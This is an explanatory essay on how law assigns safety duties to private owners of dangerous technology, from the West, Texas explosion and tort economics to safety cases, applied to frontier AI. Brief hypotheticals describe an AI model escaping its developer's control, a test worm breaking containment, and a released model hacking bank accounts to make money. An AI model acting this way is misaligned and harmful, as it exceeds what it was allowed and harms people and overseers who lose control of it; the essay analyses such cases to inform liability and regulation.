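# Public-safety duties of private developers of dangerous technologies

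## Why is the safety of a privately owned technology a public matter?

In the United States, private companies run most of the power grid, most chemical plants and nearly all of the most capable AI models. A bad enough failure in any of these can kill or ruin people who never dealt with the company that owns it. Public-safety duties are the company's obligations to those people, whether the law imposes them or the company has only promised them. People mostly disagree about who should set these duties, who should check that companies meet them, and who pays when a company doesn't.

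The West Fertilizer Company was an ordinary business that sold fertilizer, seed and farm chemicals in West, Texas, a city of about 2,800 people. In April 2013 it held 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can detonate in a fire. It stored the ammonium nitrate in plywood bins inside a wood-framed building without automatic sprinklers. On the evening of 17 April the building caught fire, and about twenty minutes after the first emergency call, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and 3 members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. It damaged more than 150 buildings, including three schools, which were empty at that hour, and a nursing home. These figures come from *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents.

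ATF, the federal bureau that investigates arson and explosions, later ruled that someone set the fire on purpose. That changes who deserves blame for the fire but has less bearing on the storage, because the wooden construction and missing sprinklers plausibly helped turn the fire into a detonation.

The losses fell almost entirely on people outside the company. Insurance-related losses came to about $230 million, but the company's liability policy covered only $1 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy. One insurer had already dropped it for failing to fix safety problems that the insurer's surveyors had found. The next insurer apparently never inspected the site, and that insurer's lawyer told investigators that a $1 million policy did not warrant much inspection. Texas required plumbers to carry $300,000 of liability insurance but did not require fertilizer stores to carry any.

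Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on others an externality. Suppose, for example, that the owner of a fertilizer store can lose at most $2 million (an invented figure for the value of the business), while an explosion would cost the neighbours $230 million. A sprinkler system that cuts the yearly chance of an explosion by 0.1 percentage points saves the neighbours an average of $230,000 a year and the owner $2,000. If the system costs $10,000 a year, even an owner with no ill will won't buy it if they consider only the company's finances. The town would still benefit from paying for it.

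The neighbours could in principle have pressed for sprinklers, or at least stopped building towards the plant, but only if they had known what was in the bins. According to a summary of the findings in The Synergist (2016), a magazine for industrial hygienists, homes and other buildings went up closer to the plant over the years while the community was unaware that it could explode. The volunteer firefighters probably did not know either. This is an information asymmetry, in which one side knows much more about the hazard than the side that stands to suffer from it.

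Owners do not always know how dangerous their technology is, but they nearly always have the access needed to find out. The owner in West may not have fully understood the danger, since the city later sued the manufacturers of the fertilizer for failing to warn the company's own operators how destructive it was. In November 2018 a worn hook gave way after decades on a transmission tower of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. The resulting fire killed 84 people and destroyed about 18,800 structures, according to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020). Residents of Paradise, the town that burned, could not have climbed the tower to check the hook. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported the finding that thorough inspections by qualified people would have revealed the wear, and that the kind of inspections PG&E actually carried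 out would not.

None of this settles what the state should do. Officials often know less than the owner, and in West, Texas, regulation fell short at every level of government. Federal lists of highly hazardous chemicals omitted ammonium nitrate, Texas left land use to its cities, and West's ordinances exempted the plant, which predated them.

### Duties, and who owes them

Private responsibility here means an owner's duty to use its own money and judgment to run the technology safely and compensate the people it harms. Public responsibility is the government's part, which includes making rules, carrying out inspections, sending fire engines and paying for what nobody else will. In West, the government did much more after the fire started than before. It provided more than $16 million in federal disaster assistance, over half of it in loans. Before the fire, federal workplace rules did not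 forbid wooden bins.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares how Europe and the United States define reasonable care. A draft EU law on AI liability, which the EU abandoned in early 2025, defined the duty as a standard of conduct, set by national or EU law, for avoiding damage to interests such as life, physical integrity and property. American courts look to the customs and standards of a trade, but following custom is not always a sufficient defense. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had fallen short of the duty because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. The duty can therefore require more than an industry customarily does, but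 courts usually enforce it only after someone has been harmed and sues.

A legislature can impose a safety duty by statute, and the state can enforce it whether or not anyone has been harmed. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report something, such as a safety plan or an accident, while a substantive duty requires it to keep the risk below some standard. For example, a law that made fertilizer stores tell the fire department what they keep would impose a disclosure duty, and a law that made them keep it in concrete would impose a substantive one. California's frontier AI law mostly requires disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would add a duty of care and a federal power to stop a release.

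Disclosure duties and substantive duties overlap in practice. A company that must publish its safety plan may write a better one, and a substantive duty is hard to enforce unless the company also has to disclose something.

### Four ways of dividing the work

Societies have tried several arrangements for dividing responsibility between owner and state, usually more than one at a time.

The oldest approach leaves the owner free to act and lets courts award damages after harm. The city of West was in litigation with two ammonium nitrate manufacturers and a broker for four and a half years and settled in January 2018 for nearly $10.5 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. People who had lost relatives, health or property filed hundreds of other cases, most of which have settled. The lawsuits did bring victims money, but it came years later and from suppliers,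 because the company that had stored the fertilizer was bankrupt.

Companies and government can also cooperate voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, tests new AI models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No statute requires developers to sign these agreements. Voluntary cooperation can start quickly and can provide information that no law yet covers, but it depends on companies choosing to take part. For example, in June 2013, two months after the fertilizer explosion in West, Texas, the Texas Department of Insurance asked 95 fertilizer facilities who insured them, and 12 answered.

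A third possibility is private checking under government supervision, which Texas uses for amusement rides. The operator must carry insurance, the insurer must inspect each ride at least once a year, and the operator files the inspection certificate with the state. An insurer with its own money at stake has reason to inspect carefully, and there is some evidence for this in the fertilizer trade. When a wooden fertilizer storage building in Bryan, Texas, burned down in 2009, forcing an evacuation of more than 80,000 people, the owner's insurer required it to rebuild in concrete. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much the insurer could lose. At West, the earlier insurer inspected every year but never focused on the ammonium nitrate, and its successor stood to lose only $1 million. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that requiring higher coverage would probably lead to more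 rigorous inspections. A 2015 bill to require insurance for fertilizer storage facilities failed in the Texas legislature.

Finally, a statute can impose duties that a regulator enforces. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program, an operator that holds certain listed chemicals must work out how an accidental release would affect the area beyond its site and share the result with officials and the public. The people of West lacked something close to this. Ammonium nitrate was not on the list, so the company did not have to do this analysis for the stock that exploded. Such a duty is only as good as the legislature's or regulator's foresight about what it should cover, which is a serious worry for a technology that changes quickly.

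The arrangements depend on each other. For instance, Kierans and colleagues argue that a voluntary standard, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already affect American negligence suits because a court can treat it as evidence of reasonable practice.

### What is different about frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A company trains it on a huge amount of data, producing a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Lawmakers need a test they can apply before anyone knows what a new model can do, so they mostly count the computation used in training, which is a crude proxy for danger but one that developers can measure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER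 Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, and the European Commission can designate other models.

Lawmakers focus on a fairly consistent set of harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine frontier AI laws, bills and codes, finds that every US bill in the comparison covers cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. Most add loss of control, meaning roughly that a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

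US laws and bills set the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The 2013 fertilizer plant explosion in West, Texas, killed 15 people and caused nearly $250 million in losses, so it would not have met either threshold, though it might have qualified based on the number of people injured.

The likelihood of such events is much less clear than their severity. The evidence so far is strongest for cyber risk. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, observes that the likelihood and timing of the most serious outcomes remain uncertain.

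A frontier developer resembles the operator of a chemical plant or a reactor in that it could cause others losses far beyond its means to pay, and outsiders can see little of its testing. In other respects, its technology is unusual to regulate.

Ammonium nitrate is heavy and stays where its owner puts it. Most of the people hurt at West were within 1,500 feet of the blast, so distance rules could have helped a great deal. A model's weights are a file that anyone who obtains it can copy almost for free, and a buffer zone can't contain a model that people use over the internet. But while the weights stay on the company's own machines, the developer can correct or withdraw the model for every user at once, which no plant owner can do with its product. The developer loses that ability if the weights are stolen or openly published.

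Older safety law also depends heavily on knowing what a thing is for. An inspector can ask whether a bin is fit to hold fertilizer. But an AI model may both write software and answer questions about viruses, so the danger lies in what it can do rather than in any declared use. Kierans and colleagues see this as the main reason the EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models separately from "high-risk" applications such as software that ranks job candidates.

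The West company built its fertilizer store in 1961 and was still using it in 2013, but AI developers revise or replace their leading models within months, sometimes weeks. A safety assessment can therefore be out of date before a regulator has finished reviewing it.

A model can be dangerous before anyone buys it, and this may be the difference that matters most for the law. A thief can steal the weights during development. A company can also use an unreleased model for its own research for months, with wide permissions and no outside observer. Kierans and colleagues identify this internal use as a risk in its own right. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not cover internal use. A reactor is the better analogy here because it is hazardous from the day it starts running, whoever buys the electricity. The analogy is weaker on the probabilities, because engineers understand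 quite well how a reactor melts down, while nobody has comparable knowledge of how, or whether, a developer would lose control of a model.

### The position in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety. The measures covered in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a mid-November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, are all still proposals. Developers have instead signed a voluntary White House accord. Several states have passed their own laws. Tam lists California's, in force since January 2026; New York's, which takes effect in January 2027; an Illinois law requiring annual independent audits from 2028; and a narrower Connecticut law on internal reporting and whistleblowers. According to CSIS's comparison, the EU's binding rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

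## When are lawsuits enough to make a developer careful?

The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful when a precaution costs less than the damages the company would otherwise expect to pay. At West that threat was weak, because the fertilizer company had $1 million in liability insurance and few other assets. A frontier developer has much more to lose, but it could also do much more harm, and its victims might struggle to prove who was responsible.

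### Negligence and strict liability

American courts decide most accident cases under the rule of negligence, which makes an injurer pay only if it took less care than it should have. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from Learned Hand, the judge who had also decided the tugboat radio case of 1932. His opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) concerns the Anna C, a barge that broke loose from a New York pier in January 1944. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The attendant had left the evening before and had no good excuse for being away.

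Hand reasoned that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of precautions (B). An owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. In a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs constantly shifted the moored barges, he thought it fair to require an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss. He left open whether the owner needed anyone aboard at night.

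Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Hand put no numbers into the formula. Courts can at least draw on long experience of how often barges break loose. Nobody has such a record for AI models that escape their developer's control, so opposing sides in a lawsuit could propose values of P that differ a thousandfold.

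Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2008) notes that courts reserve this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. In his simplest model, a company that can pay for all the harm it does takes the same care under strict liability as under negligence. Strict liability makes it pay for every accident, so it takes every precaution that saves more than it costs. It takes the same precautions under negligence because doing so frees it from liability.

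The rules affect the amount of dangerous activity differently. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to count them when it decides how much of the activity to do. Shavell gives research and development as an example of behaviour that courts would find hard to include in a negligence standard. A court might therefore examine how carefully an AI developer tested a model, but not whether the developer should have trained it that year.

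### Shavell's comparison with regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits with safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. He considered four things: whether the company or the state knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability works well for ordinary accidents, but that the state should directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

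A companion paper gives the reasoning in mathematical form. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. Society wants the company to minimize x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company with assets y, whose victims sue successfully with probability q, minimizes

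x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, since nobody can collect more than the company has. If the harm exceeds the assets, or if victims sometimes fail to sue, the company spends too little on care. A regulator can avoid this by ordering the precaution directly. But Shavell assumes the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

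One argument for lawsuits is that they leave the choice of precautions to the frontier developer, which knows more about its models than any official does. But the regulator's ignorance matters less in this industry than in most, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Officials could study each company individually, which they could not do for every fertilizer store in Texas.

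How much a developer knows about its technology's dangers also depends on how hard it looks for them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company might avoid investigating or documenting a danger for fear that a plaintiff will later use the record to prove negligence. They suggest that legislatures could require such investigations or treat them as evidence of care.

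How much the threat of lawsuits deters a company also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the developer that releases models most eagerly may be the one that most underestimates their danger. Larger damages would do little to restrain a company that is convinced it will never have to pay them.

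The strongest argument for relying on lawsuits is their lower administrative cost, since a regulator needs funding every year and lawsuits cost money only after harm has happened. Each case is expensive, however. Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. There are also so few frontier developers to supervise that the savings from not having a regulator are probably small compared with the potential losses.

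### When the company cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility treats every possible accident as if it would cost at most $100 million.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a precaution would cost an AI developer $60 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. That reduction of 9 in 10,000 is worth $90 million a year to society, so the developer ought to take the precaution. But if the developer is worth $20 billion, that is the most it can lose. Under strict liability, the precaution would then save it 9/10,000 of $20 billion, or $18 million a year, which is less than the $60 million the precaution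 costs.

Negligence changes the calculation slightly. If a court would correctly find the developer negligent without the precaution, taking it lets the developer escape all liability, even for the disasters that still happen. The developer then saves the full 1/1,000 of $20 billion, or $20 million a year, which is still only a third of the precaution's cost.

| Expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
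|---|---|---|
| To society | 100 | 70 |
| To the developer under strict liability | 20 | 62 |
| To the developer under negligence | 20 | 60 |

With these figures, the precaution pays for itself under negligence once the developer is worth more than $60 billion, and under strict liability at about $67 billion. This matches Shavell's general result that negligence starts to induce proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does, though not when assets are very low. Some frontier developers belong to technology groups that could pay such sums, so lawsuits could be enough to make them careful about a $100 billion disaster, but not a larger one. A company's market value may also collapse in the disaster, leaving victims with much less than the company was worth the day before.

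The calculation leaves out reputation, criminal law and the staff's own wish not to kill anyone. These might lead the developer to take the precaution anyway, but under strict liability they would together have to be worth at least $42 million a year to the developer.

The chance of escaping suit makes the problem worse. If victims could trace the disaster to the developer only half the time, the saving under strict liability would fall from $18 million to $9 million. Economists usually propose raising damages in proportion, so that a company that gets caught half the time pays double. But doubling a $100 billion judgment would have no effect on a developer worth $20 billion, because it already could not pay the original amount.

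### What American law already requires, and where proof fails

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that US tort law, the judge-made law of civil wrongs, already imposes a duty of care on everyone, so AI developers owe one without a new statute. A developer owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have never used its products. It can breach the duty in the way it develops, stores or releases a model.

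In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. In another, a user asks a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. According to the paper, the developer could plausibly be liable in both cases if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. A court would often treat a breach of a relevant safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, but following the regulations does not usually guarantee that a company will win.

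Courts have only recently begun to hear suits about general-purpose models. In 2025 a federal judge allowed a mother's wrongful death suit against Character.AI and Google to proceed. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming an intense bond with a chatbot (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). Such cases will help settle what developers owe their chatbots' users. They are less informative about liability for a catastrophe that harms strangers, who would face several further difficulties in proving their case.

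Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. A plaintiff must show that something the developer did caused the model's behaviour, and that this behaviour caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. Another company may also have modified the model, so each company can blame the other.

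When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts tend to accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and developers have weakened it by publicly warning of such misuse. But courts have room to interpret foreseeability, and some have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for predictable misuse. Since each state has its own tort law, the same attack could produce a valid claim in one state and none in another.

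The plaintiff must also show what the developer did wrong, and most of the evidence will be inside the company. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from the law on defective products. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help the people whose bank accounts the model hacked into, if they could identify the model.

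Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and partly accounts for the benefits developers create for others. But he thinks liability alone would be inadequate and in some ways perverse. Society depends on developers to find out what their models can do, and the fear of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look or not to tell anyone. He therefore calls for the government or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

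Lawsuits are also slow. A claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before then, so judges have few chances to clarify the law. A developer could build several more generations of models before learning what reasonable care had required.

### Four proposed repairs

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill the advocacy group published for state legislatures in July 2026, would impose strict liability on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing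 that the model acted autonomously. Victims could recover the whole loss from any one of the developers that contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. Developers that publish a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

The bill would remove the dispute over whether the developer was careless, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. It would also do little to ensure that the developer could pay damages. Its definition of a developer includes a parent company that manages day-to-day AI development, which would make it harder for the parent to avoid liability by using a subsidiary with few assets. But the Future of Life Institute did not include any requirement to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. The developer in the worked example would still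 save $18 million by spending $60 million.

The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful work. Developers pay for all the harm they cause, up to the limit of their assets, but collect only part of the benefit, because much of the value of a new medicine or better software goes to other people. A negligence rule reduces this problem because careful developers don't have to pay. It is unclear how much useful work strict liability would prevent. The answer probably depends on how often disasters happen, since a developer that expects almost never to cause one should also expect to pay almost nothing.

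Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way around the limit on assets. When a developer causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he argues, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still has the money. Suppose that the weakness behind the $100 billion disaster also causes a minor accident about once in ten years, and that the same precaution cuts the yearly chance of that accident to 1 in 100. Adding $800 million in punitive damages to each minor accident would save the careful developer another $72 million a year. With the original $18 million, the total saving would be $90 million a year, which equals the precaution's value to society.

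To set the right sum, however, a court would have to estimate the chance of a major accident that did not happen. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution rarely allows an award ten or more times the compensation. If the minor accident did $5 million of damage, an $800 million award would be 160 times the compensation. A legislature could change the rule about recklessness but not the constitutional limit. Weil's scheme also works only if minor accidents come before the major one, and it would give developers a strong reason to hide the minor ones.

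Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's money available for losses that exceed the developer's assets. Shavell's 1986 paper explains why a developer with limited assets would not buy enough insurance voluntarily. Without the precaution, full cover for the $100 billion disaster would cost at least $100 million a year, of which $80 million would pay for losses that the uninsured developer would never have borne. If the law required full cover and the insurer could verify the precaution, the premium for a careful developer would fall to about $10 million. The developer would then take the precaution, because the precaution and insurance together would cost $70 million a year, compared with $100 million for insurance alone. Premiums are also due every year, which may affect a company's decisions more reliably than the remote prospect of a lawsuit.

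Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that an insurance requirement tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When they cannot, careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and an insured company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. An insurer can check in an afternoon whether a fertilizer store has sprinklers, but verifying that a developer has properly tested an AI model for dangerous behaviour is a research problem.

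The more basic objection is that insurers may be unwilling to sell the policy. They usually cap their coverage, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that catastrophic AI risks may be too uncertain and too large to insure at all. If insurers covered only the first $1 billion, the developer in the example still couldn't pay for four-fifths of the disaster. A strict requirement might also shut out smaller companies, including some that could have operated safely.

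The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the country's reactor operators contribute, up to a fixed amount for each reactor. The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of the insurance and these contributions, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses.

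A pool like this could give AI developers a financial interest in each other's safety. Suppose five developers are each worth $20 billion and liable for an equal share of any disaster that one of them causes. The developer that needs the precaution still saves only $18 million by taking it, but the five together save $90 million, so the other four would gain by insisting on it or helping to pay. They would need to inspect a competitor's laboratory, though, which competitors rarely allow. A single disaster could also bankrupt all five, whereas the nuclear pool spreads the cost over dozens of reactors.

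Critics of the Price-Anderson Act usually object that its cap on nuclear operators' liability is a subsidy. Losses above the cap fall on the victims or the taxpayer, so the operator has no financial reason to prevent them. A cap on AI liability would have the same defect, and perhaps a worse one, because nobody can say how large the worst accident might be. It is also hard to tell how much the Act has improved reactor safety, because nuclear operators also need a federal licence and must admit federal inspectors.

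## What forms can a statutory safety duty take?

A statute can let the state act before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit usually has to wait until someone is. Such a statute can take roughly five forms. The legislature can order a company to keep its risks low, prescribe particular precautions, make the company write and follow a safety plan, make it argue that its system is safe, or forbid it to start without permission. The choice determines who has to prove what, and how soon the state can act. Many statutes combine several forms. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have required frontier developers both to follow a written safety plan and to take reasonable care.

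### The general duty

Section 2 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires employers, with the same qualification, to run their businesses without exposing other people to risks to their health or safety. A British business that stored ammonium nitrate fertilizer in plywood bins would owe this second duty to its neighbours even if no specific rule mentioned the chemical.

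The courts had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). According to the Barbados Labour Department's notes on the case, *Reasonably Practicable*, an underground roadway collapsed and killed a man named Edwards, and the Board argued that shoring it up would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make every such road secure unless it could prove that this was not reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's summary of the judgment (2017). The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board had not shown this, and Edwards's widow won.

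The British test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula, which lets an owner skip any precaution that costs more than the harm it would avert. If a precaution would avert $90 million of harm a year, Hand's formula requires it only if it costs less than that, while the British test might require it even at $150 million.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, gives two easy examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*, whose title abbreviates "as low as reasonably practicable". Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. HSE has no formula for the cases in between. It believes that a larger risk should require a larger disproportion, and that an accident killing ten people should count for more than ten accidents killing one each, but it concedes that the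 courts have settled neither point. Lord Mance objected to the test itself in a later case, *Baker*, as the British safety magazine SHP reported.

HSE also disregards whether a particular company can afford a precaution. A developer worth $20 billion would therefore owe the same precautions against a $100 billion disaster as one worth $1 trillion. The poorer company still couldn't pay for the disaster, but it couldn't use its limited finances to justify omitting a precaution.

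A prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a risk. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone was hurt, because the Court of Appeal decided in a 1993 case against the Science Museum that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*, the prosecutor does not have to identify a specific failing either. Under section 40 of the Act, the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did, but only on the balance of probabilities, according to HSE's *Proving the offence*.

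In February 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to put this burden of proof back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have had to consider what precautions were practicable in order to comply with the law (Hansard 1975). The same reasoning applies well to a frontier developer, which holds nearly all the evidence about its own testing.

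The Act also addresses the worry that companies will avoid looking for dangers because the findings could be used to sue them. Section 6 requires anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work to do the research needed to discover its risks and, where reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimize them.

The weakness of a general duty is that it is vague, especially for new technology. HSE usually compares a company's precautions with accepted good practice. Where none exists, inspectors have to estimate the risk and weigh it against the cost of reducing it, and HSE admits that these estimates are generally least certain for unlikely but severe events. That would be the normal situation with frontier AI. Section 40 would at least place some of the burden of this uncertainty on the developer.

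The American general duty clause, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, is much narrower. It requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and it protects only their own employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must prove four things, listed in its letter *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause* (2003): employees faced a hazard, the hazard was recognized, it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and a feasible and useful way to correct it existed. In Britain, the employer would have to show that no such remedy was reasonably practicable.

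To show that a hazard was recognized, OSHA can point to what the employer knew, what its industry knew, or common sense, according to Safety News Alert's *OSHA General Duty Clause*. But whether a hazard counts as recognized depends heavily on how it is described. When a falling limb electrocuted a worker for the Davey Tree Expert Company, a judge threw out OSHA's citation because the crew had used an accepted method of trimming trees. The Labor Department replied that the hazard was a limb touching a power line, which everyone in the trade recognized, according to the review commission's decision in the case.

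The clause has nonetheless covered some unusual dangers. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld its use against SeaWorld, which had let trainers perform with orcas without enough protection. Morgan Lewis' *OSHA's Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025) describes OSHA's later proposal to exempt risks intrinsic to sport and entertainment. A similar clause for AI might cover hazards that developers have themselves warned about. Proving that a feasible remedy existed would be harder, and senators now discussing a duty of care for frontier developers will have to decide who must prove it.

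### The detailed rule

A detailed rule specifies the precaution a company must take, such as storing ammonium nitrate in concrete bins. Companies know what is required, and inspectors can check it quickly. An inspector only has to prove that the company broke the rule, and can act as soon as it does, even if nobody was in danger. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), if a British law says "shall" without qualification, a defendant cannot argue that compliance was difficult or even impossible.

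The drawback of specific rules is that someone has to foresee the danger first, which is why the federal rules did not cover the bins in West. A weak rule can be worse than none, because OSHA uses the general duty clause only where no standard covers the hazard.

A detailed rule about how to test an AI model for dangerous behaviour could be obsolete before it took effect. Detailed rules are more promising for things that change slowly, such as controls on who may enter a data centre or copy a file.

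### The duty to plan and follow the plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) describes a third approach, in which the state requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and follow it. American meat plants have such a duty. Each plant must identify the steps at which contamination could occur, set a limit for each step, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether it met the limit.

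Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries where companies differ too much for a single rule and regulators cannot easily measure the result. The second condition holds for frontier AI because nobody can measure a model's probability of causing a catastrophe.

If a statute requires a company to write a safety plan and follow it, the state has to prove that the plan is missing or that the company departed from it. A company that follows a bad plan does not violate the statute unless the statute also sets a standard for what the plan must achieve. This gives the company a reason to promise little and to word its promises vaguely. Officials can object to a weak plan before anything goes wrong, but only if the statute gives them that power and they know enough to recognize the plan's weaknesses.

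### The safety case

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that a government inspection the month before the explosion had been too superficial to test the platform's safety.

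Cullen recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to HSE, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. The operator had to identify the major hazards on its installation and show that it controlled them, and it could not operate unless HSE accepted the safety case.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The paper also sketches a safety case for an AI model, with the objective of keeping the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries to, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports by outsiders who tried to make it misbehave. The case applies only until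 the model has improved beyond a stated margin, when the developer must write a new one.

A safety framework, the developer's general plan for handling severe risks, would not be enough by itself. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case must also justify the framework, by showing why a model that stays below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough to release. The regulator treats the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, and can withhold approval if the arguments fail. HSE, for example, can reject a safety case, ask for a different design or stop further work.

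The figure of 1 in 10 million also shows how much a developer may have to prove in a safety case. Engineers can calculate such a figure for a pump from the failure records of its parts, but no existing test could establish it for a language model. A developer can avoid this problem by arguing that its model is too weak to do serious harm, but only while that remains true. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous models. It is unclear whether this counts against safety cases or against building those models.

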